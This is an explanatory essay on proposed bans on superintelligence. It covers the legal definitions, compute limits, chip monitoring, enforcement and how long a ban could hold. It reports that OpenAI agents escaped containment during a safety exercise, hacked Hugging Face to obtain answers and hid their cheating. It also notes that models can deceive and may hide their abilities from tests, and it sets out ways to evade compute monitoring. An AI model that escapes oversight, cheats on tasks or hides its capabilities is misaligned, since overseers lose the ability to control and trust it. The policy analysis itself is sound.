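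Yudkowsky and others therefore want to combine enhancement with a halt to AI development. They think the control problem is too hard for today's researchers to solve in the time available. A halt would give enhanced people time to grow up and work on it.

A halt that worked would also answer a second worry, that enhanced people might use their talents to speed up dangerous AI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, said that iterated selection and brain emulation might be the only two ways to raise intelligence enough to improve the odds of solving the problem in time. It left open whether smarter people would make the world safer. They might be wiser, but they might also speed up dangerous AI more than safe AI, because many people can work at once on making AI more capable, while safety research is harder to divide up.

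### Can others trust an enhanced person?

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it was docile. A commenter in *SRG 4* replaced "machine" with "person" throughout his argument and asked whether it still worked. The argument largely holds, because a person far more intelligent than everyone else could also deceive them or seize power. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that society has no reliable way to instil chosen values in people, despite a long history of trying.

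This worry is moderate for enhanced children, who would think at roughly human speed and grow up in different families. If some turned out to be dangerous, others could oppose them. Emulations would be harder to restrain because they can be copied and run faster. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could do a century of thinking in about five weeks. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would be better coordinated than any human organisation, and its members might no longer behave like the person they were copied from.

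Before relying on emulations, people would have to choose someone trustworthy, confirm that the copy was faithful, and make sure that it stayed trustworthy as it changed. Bostrom described this direct solution as starting with a benign mind and making it more intelligent. It may be easier than giving good values to a machine designed from scratch, but it still requires solving a control problem.

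## What would a ban on superintelligence have to prohibit?

Enhanced people would need decades to grow up, and tool AI is safe only while nobody builds a superintelligent agent, so a ban on superintelligence would help with both problems. But a law has to make clear what it prohibits, and nobody has built a superintelligence or agreed on where it begins. In a written answer in November 2025, the British minister Baroness Lloyd acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about the subject (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

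Lawmakers have previously set limits on research that scientists could not yet reach. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a speaker recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed in 1984 that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At the time, nobody could keep one alive for nearly that long. The rule is easy to apply because anyone can count days, but there is no obvious equivalent measure for superintelligence.

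### Capability, compute or research

A ban could cover AI systems with certain abilities, training runs above a certain size, or research that might lead to superintelligence.

A rule about capability could forbid training any model able to outwit any government. That is exactly what people fear, but a company may not learn that it has broken the rule until the model already exists.

A compute threshold can stop the company in advance, because developers can calculate the size of a run from their plans. For an ordinary language model,

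training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers that the model uses at each step, and the tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The weakness of this rule is that the number says little about what the finished model will be able to do.

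A rule about research would keep people from discovering the methods that make superintelligence possible. It would have to describe ideas, including ones nobody has had yet, rather than quantities.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal combines all three. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. No government has adopted it, and they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. States that joined would promise not to develop superintelligence, and not to allow work that brings it materially closer. Most of the detail is in four numerical limits:

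| Limit | Rule | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Nobody may train a new model with more | It is slightly below the scale of good models in August 2025, which did not seem dangerous, and leaves a margin for better algorithms |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further | States cannot stop people using models that are free to download, but they can prevent large changes to them |
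| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Anyone who wants to use more needs approval and monitoring | Models of this size have seemed harmless, and hobbyists would not exceed it by accident |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep any larger group of chips in a monitored facility | Few individuals own this many, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce |

An H100-equivalent is as much computing speed as one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

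The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at a realistic speed, would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in about 28 hours. A limit on training is therefore of little use unless inspectors know where the large groups of chips are.

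Many existing models are over the main limit. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about five times the limit. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were above it in mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones above the limit.

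A developer who wanted to train a model with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques from an approved list, and the inspectors could demand changes. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

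Limits on compute would not be enough by themselves, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train a model across scattered computers or otherwise evade the limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

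The technical body would divide this research into work that states must monitor and work that they must forbid. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden work.

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an executive council, which could later admit other members. Scher and colleagues give them this role because the two countries lead in AI and no agreement could work without both. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either country could therefore block a permanent tightening of the rules.

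### Higher caps

Anthony Aguirre, whose plan would permit tool AI, suggested looser caps of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for running one. His training cap is a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty and would have allowed the models of early 2025. The cap on running equals the full speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. It covers a gap left by a training limit, since a finished model can often do more when it has more computing power.

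Before either proposal, in 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide cap on the compute anyone could use to develop an AI system. Choosing the level of such a cap is hard because a higher one preserves more of AI's benefits but offers less protection if danger begins at a smaller scale than expected.

### What counts as superintelligence?

The Statement on Superintelligence, a public declaration from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement, but it has no legal force and doesn't explain how a prohibition would work.

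Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system fits this description, so the draft presumes that developers who exceed the training limits without permission were trying to build a superintelligence. A prosecutor would have to prove only how much compute they used.

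US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or is capable of working out and executing a plan that would destroy humanity or strip it of power.

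The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

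People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could also face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution, according to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027.

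**The British bill.** The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September 2026. The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention human-level performance.

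Because developers might recognise such a system too late, the bill also covers what it calls precursors. It lists four skills as warning signs: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the system can act without meaningful human direction. Trying to improve these skills materially would be an offence, and automating AI research would be a separate one. The bill sets no compute threshold, but the largest suppliers of compute would have to keep a register of their customers and report how they shared out their capacity.

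Individuals who developed or ran a superintelligence could go to prison for life. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the model destroyed.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. Private members' bills like this one very rarely pass, because they lack parliamentary time and government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government does not consider a ban the right approach, although it is exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

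Even the same campaigners have used more than one definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel also proposed, describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system that could secretly disable the police would fit the bill's definition but might not fit the amendment's, because it might not upend international stability.

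### How the four texts would treat one system

Suppose that a company trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The model does most kinds of desk work better than experts, breaks into computer networks unaided, and designs and runs its own AI experiments. It still learns slowly from experience, and it could not overthrow a government or overpower the police. If each text were law where the company operates, the results would be:

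| Text | Is the model superintelligent? | Could the company build it lawfully? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No, because people are still better at some tasks | Yes |
| Draft treaty | No, because it could not destroy humanity | No, because the run is 30 times the limit |
| American bill | Probably, because it beats people at most tasks | No, and the pause would cover it even if it were not superintelligent |
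| British bill | No, because the authorities could still stop it | No, if the company meant to improve its hacking or to automate AI research |

Suppose a rival finds a better training method and builds an equally capable model with only 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The American pause would no longer apply, so the outcome would depend on whether the model counted as superintelligent. The draft treaty would require approval, which the inspectors would refuse because the new method was not on their list. The result under the British bill would not change, since its offences don't depend on compute.

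All four definitions depend on what a system can do, not on whether it has goals. A superhuman version of Bengio's Scientist AI could be illegal under the American bill even if it only answered questions. Aguirre's plan would allow the same system because it would not be autonomous. Lawmakers who want to keep tool AI as a safer alternative would need to write an exception for it, and the exception would have to account for how easily someone can turn a predictor into an agent.

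### Would it already be illegal to build today's models?

The compute limits would cover today's frontier models. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, but outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is twice the American limit and 20 times the limit in the draft treaty. The leading models of late 2026 almost certainly took far more. Either text would stop companies from training successors to these models, at least for a time.

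It is less clear whether any of today's models would count as superintelligent. AI agents have solved famous mathematical problems, but the best models still fail at much ordinary office work. A court applying the American bill would have to decide which tasks to count, and whether to compare a model with an average person or an expert. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September was broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models could plausibly meet that test.

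The American bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and modifying one's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar described this part of the bill as a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because current models can already deceive people, so a ban could make the best of them illegal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

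The British bill would be less strict about current models. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all broken into other companies' systems, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes, so they probably already have the hacking skill on the British list. The bill would allow models to have that skill but ban improving it, so people could keep using these models unless the Home Secretary issued an emergency order.

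The bill would be more likely to restrict research inside the laboratories. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol train Luna, which would probably be an offence if done in Britain, because no person approved each important step in advance. The bill does not apply to work done wholly abroad, so it would not affect OpenAI's work in California.

### Finding out too late

The main objection to banning a capability is that developers discover it only after training. Scher and colleagues agree. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so they set a low limit on compute instead.

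The British bill relies on warning signs instead. A company can be guilty of recklessness even if it never meant to build a superintelligence. If its work materially improves one of the four skills, the law presumes a substantial risk, and the court must consider whether the company ignored warnings or test results. This would give companies a strong reason to test models during training. The approach works only if the tests reveal what a model can do, and a capable model might hide its abilities.

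A ban based on capability alone would rely on people being able to destroy a superintelligence after it was built. One duty that Sanders and Casar give the new American agency is to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The agency could destroy a real superintelligence only if people could already control it or if it happened not to resist. The bill therefore depends heavily on its other provisions, the pause and the review of plans, to prevent that situation from arising.

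### Keeping the limits up to date

Compute limits go out of date as algorithms improve. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in late 2026 is likely to be considerably more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. Besides the research ban, Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body could lower the thresholds, and that the monitored training runs would give it early warning of how capable smaller models were becoming. The British bill sets no numerical limit, and ministers would have to review the precautions it requires at least every six months.

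But one assumption behind the draft treaty may already be out of date. The treaty lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that these could do much to advance superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers train models that can largely automate AI research, a treaty will have to control how people use those models as well as how they train new ones. Today's models may not be that capable, because they are still weak at inventing new methods, but they are much closer than models were when the treaty was written. A new draft would probably have to restrict what existing models may work on, which is more intrusive than counting FLOP and harder to check.

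### Ordinary science and free speech

Research bans raise a different objection because they also restrict people who don't want to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary here because limiting only compute would let progress continue through better algorithms. To keep the ban narrow, they would allow and even encourage work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

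The boundary between applications and general methods would be hard to draw. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017 as a better way to translate text. Under the draft treaty, it might have looked like permitted research on an application, but it became one of the most important advances in general AI. A cautious official would have to forbid a lot of harmless work to block the next such advance.

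The ban might also extend beyond machine learning. Scher and colleagues would allow restrictions on brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, if that research seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Brain emulation depends on the same maps, so a treaty meant to give enhanced people time to solve the control problem could block one way to enhance them.

ControlAI's bill for Britain could criminalise work that helps defend computer networks, because a model that finds security flaws for its owner to fix needs many of the same skills as one that breaks in. Developers accused of intentionally improving a model's ability to hack could not argue in their defence that they meant to do good or that the work was part of other research. The bill requires the government to publish evidence that its precautions go no further than the risk demands, but this requirement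 covers the detailed regulations, not the main offence. Parliament would therefore need to add an exception for defensive work.

A ban on publishing research would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A court might well find a ban on ideas for training AI more efficiently harder to justify, because the nuclear law covers a fairly distinct body of knowledge about weapons and nuclear fuel, while these ideas are mostly ordinary mathematics and software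 that thousands of people already teach and publish.

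## Could a ban be verified and enforced?

Inspectors could verify a ban on large training runs mainly by monitoring chips. Ideas and software are easy to copy and hide, but a large run needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding the ones people already own, and making sure nobody trains forbidden models on the monitored chips. Inspectors would need to do all three, because someone could evade the ban by defeating any one of these checks.

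### Tracking new chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the special memory that AI chips need. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories produce nearly all the processors for AI chips. Inspectors there could record each chip and follow it through packaging, testing and shipping until it was installed at a declared site. Under the draft treaty, a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

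Manufacturers already keep sales records, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China despite these restrictions. China is also developing its own chip supply chain, so tracking would work only if China let inspectors into its factories.

### Finding the chips already sold

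Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The large data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue hold only 15% of the chips.

The draft treaty would give countries 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would use sales records, electricity data, satellite images and interviews with technicians to look for undeclared groups.

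These methods work well for big sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

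A country that tried hard might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the weakest part of the system. They add that the 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### What could a hidden cluster do?

The time a training run takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

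where utilisation is the share of a chip's full speed that the run achieves in practice. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, 16 of them perform 8 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so they need about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. (Scher and colleagues give half these times because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast.)

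| H100s | Power | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 2 weeks | 4 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 6 hours | 23 days | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Almost certainly, unless someone hides it very well |

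A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the treaty's main limit in just over three weeks, and satellites would probably miss it. The limit is deliberately low, so breaking it would not be a disaster in itself. With today's methods, the same cluster would need more than six years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, although 10,000 chips could do it in about eight months.

### Telling training from ordinary use

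At monitored sites, owners could run existing models but not train large new ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether they comply. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Countries could begin using these fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

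Power meters can detect AI training because the chips usually work in step, calculating at high power and then exchanging results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a program that finds this cycle even when its speed drifts. In simulations with no attempt at concealment, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

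They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, it also made training take two to nearly four times as much compute.

These results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data centres, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm. The false-alarm rate over a full day was 0.1%, so a thousand honest sites would produce about one false alarm a day. Such an alarm can justify investigating a site but not punishing it.

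Inspectors could take that closer look by checking the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record it without revealing its contents. Combined with spot checks, the method would work like this:

1. A device records the time and a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change.
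2. The owner declares what the chips were doing.
3. Inspectors choose a small part of the declared work and run it again on computers that both sides trust.
4. If the results don't match the recorded hashes, they investigate.

Engineers still have to make the repeated calculations match reliably, since the same model can give slightly different results on different runs.

Ideally, the chips would count their own operations and stop when they reached a permitted total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most, including this kind of counter, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues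 hope that engineers could cut the four years of rollout to one or two by adding the technology to existing chips.

According to Ansari, such hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can find evidence of tampering. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that proposals for chips that enforce rules are still mostly policy ideas rather than designs that anyone could build.

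Until the technology is ready, a treaty would rely on cameras and inspectors who stay at the site. The inspectors could also fit slow cables between groups of chips, which would hinder training more than running a finished model, because training usually sends far more data between chips. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, which is reliable but loses the benefits the treaty was meant to preserve.

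### How fast do better algorithms weaken a limit?

Even with perfect inspections, a fixed limit on compute would eventually stop being effective, because algorithms keep improving. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement each year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 6.4.

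Other estimates vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds about four to eight times, with wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* thinks that the rate could be ten times or more, but warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter some estimates almost tenfold. Three times a year is a reasonable central figure. The table shows what different rates would do to a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over five years:

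| Yearly improvement | What 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be worth in today's terms | FLOP needed to match a 10<sup>24</sup> run today | Time for that on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6 months |
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 6 days |
| 10 times | 10<sup>29</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 21 minutes |

If the compute needed for a run falls by a factor of three each year, a run that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would need less than 10<sup>22</sup> after five years. It would then be too small to require approval under the draft treaty, and a group of chips small enough to be exempt from monitoring could complete it in a week.

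MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate of how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. It is hard to believe that this rate could continue for long, because after five years one chip could match the result of a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run in a few seconds.

Researchers also dispute whether small clusters benefit as much as large ones from algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together these features accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other known improvements added less than another tenfold, so small models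 had gained less than a hundredfold.

Most of the remaining gain seems to come from improvements that work better at larger scales. For example, transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older design, at reaching an easy target, but 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. A hundredfold gain over 11 years works out to only about 1.5 times a year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, efficiency would improve slowly on small hidden clusters, and a cap on compute would itself hold back much of the progress.

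This is good news for a ban, but it may not apply to runs close to the treaty's main limit. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with at most 29 million parameters. A 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run uses about three times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-3 did in 2020. They also did not count improvements in training data because the effect was too uncertain, and Epoch AI suspects that data account for most recent progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

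Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress won't work unless compute is limited too. This supports the draft treaty's decision to limit both.

### Other ways round the limits

Someone violating the ban could spread a training run over many small sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 H100s are together as fast as a cluster of about 1,000, and each group is small enough to stay outside the monitored facilities. The draft treaty treats chips that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were connected.

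Slow links make this approach inefficient. Suppose the groups train a model with 10 billion parameters and send two bytes for each parameter after every step. Sending those 160 billion bits over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly three minutes, while the step itself might take a second. Methods that exchange results less often reduce this delay, so the draft treaty would restrict research into them.

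A secret factory is a more distant threat. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today, and probably will be for the next few years, because the machinery is so large and complex. But as algorithms improve, simpler chips from smaller factories might become good enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controlling compute would probably stop working altogether if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

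Developers can also make finished models more capable without a large training run, by giving them more time to work on each problem, running many copies together, or finding better ways to prompt them. The draft treaty caps further training but does not restrict prompting, and its inspectors would watch for new methods that make old models much more capable.

A ban would be hardest to verify if a model could do AI research itself. Its owner could have thousands of copies work on better algorithms at a monitored site without training anything. The site's power use might look the same as if the copies were answering customers' questions.

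### Checking research

Algorithm research leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre does. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on forbidden topics, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and countries would offer them and their families asylum.

Scher and colleagues think checking research is manageable because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher called checking research one of the plan's weak points.

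A large secret project is much more likely to be exposed than a small one. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it that year is about 13% with 200 members and 82% with 20. A government could make reports less likely by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families. A few researchers with ordinary computers might look for a method that doesn't need AI chips, and inspectors would have little chance of finding them unless one of them talked.

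These checks would restrict the freedom of people who have done nothing wrong. Scientists would face limits on publishing, and foreign officials might question them about their careers. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power, and that governments could abuse better lie detectors. They recommend monitoring only large-scale computing and using technology that lets inspectors check whether a company has complied without seeing its models or data. Restrictions on research are harder to limit in this way because they apply to people and ideas.

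Military secrecy also makes verification harder, because armed forces and intelligence agencies own large computers that they will not want foreigners to inspect. The draft treaty would allow inspectors to rely more on automated checks and less on physical access at these sites, but a government might choose to hide a forbidden project there.

### What would happen to a violator?

Scher and colleagues propose a sequence of increasingly serious responses:

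1. A country with a suspicion asks for an explanation. The other country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the treaty's executive council can order an inspection. Inspectors must get access within 24 hours, and each country can face up to 20 of these inspections a year.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, demand that the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
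4. As a last resort, countries may sabotage the violator's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

Countries that refused to join would face export controls from the start. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and could also stop them from renting chips over the internet.

The United States and China each have a veto on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other might reasonably treat a refusal as evidence of cheating, but would then have to decide alone how to respond.

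The last step, a military strike, is the most dangerous. Under the draft treaty, members would not treat a limited strike on a data centre as an act of aggression, but a nuclear-armed country might retaliate anyway. The attacker could also be wrong about what the data centre was doing. Scher and colleagues would require attackers to explain publicly what they were targeting and when they would stop, and would forbid them to annex territory. The council would review the attack only afterwards. Baker and colleagues hope that threats of this kind would deter cheating well enough that nobody has to carry them out.

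There might also be little time to respond. A country that left the treaty and took over a site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 23 days. Economic sanctions usually take much longer to work. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), AI developed at full speed goes from automating coding to outperforming human scientists in every field in about 18 months, and the second half of that progress takes only three months.

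Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give other countries much more warning, because a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring because it would let people keep using the AI they already have.

### How long might a ban last?

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, but an example gives a sense of the timescale. Suppose such a model needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with today's methods, which is the cap that Aguirre suggested, and a cheat is willing to spend a year training it. In a year, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so they fall short by a factor of six. The table shows how many years of better algorithms it would take to close the gap:

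| Hidden H100s | Improving 1.5 times a year | Improving 3 times a year | Improving 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 20 | 7.5 | 3.6 |

The training run adds another year, so if a ban began now and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it might hold for about three to five years against a hidden cluster of 1,000 to 10,000 chips. If restrictions on research and compute slowed that improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the ban might hold for about six to eleven years. It could last for decades, as Scher and colleagues want, only if algorithms almost stopped improving.

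These estimates would be too optimistic if danger began at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because 10,000 well-hidden chips could reach that total in eight months. A single breakthrough could also make a ban fail sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Delaying the ban would also shorten the time it could last. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so inspectors would have many more chips to find. Developers would also have more time to train models that could help anyone breaking the ban with the research.

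Baker and colleagues doubt that any verification system could keep a particular AI ability out of reach indefinitely, but they think one could give people time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Limits on making chips and on expensive experiments with algorithms could extend that time, but would have considerable downsides.

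## Would rival companies and states agree to stop?

Inspections can enforce a ban only once the main developers have agreed to one. Many people doubt they will, because each would expect the others to refuse or cheat. A simple game theory model shows when that fear would prevent an agreement.

Suppose that two developers, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. For each of them, sole success is worth 10, mutual restraint 6, and being beaten 0. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, which is worth −100 to both. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. A developer's average payoff is then:

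| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | −100*p* |
| **Build** | 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* | 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* |

If the other developer holds back, building is the better choice only if 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* is more than 6, so *p* must be below about 3.6%. Below that level the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AIs, and both developers will build.

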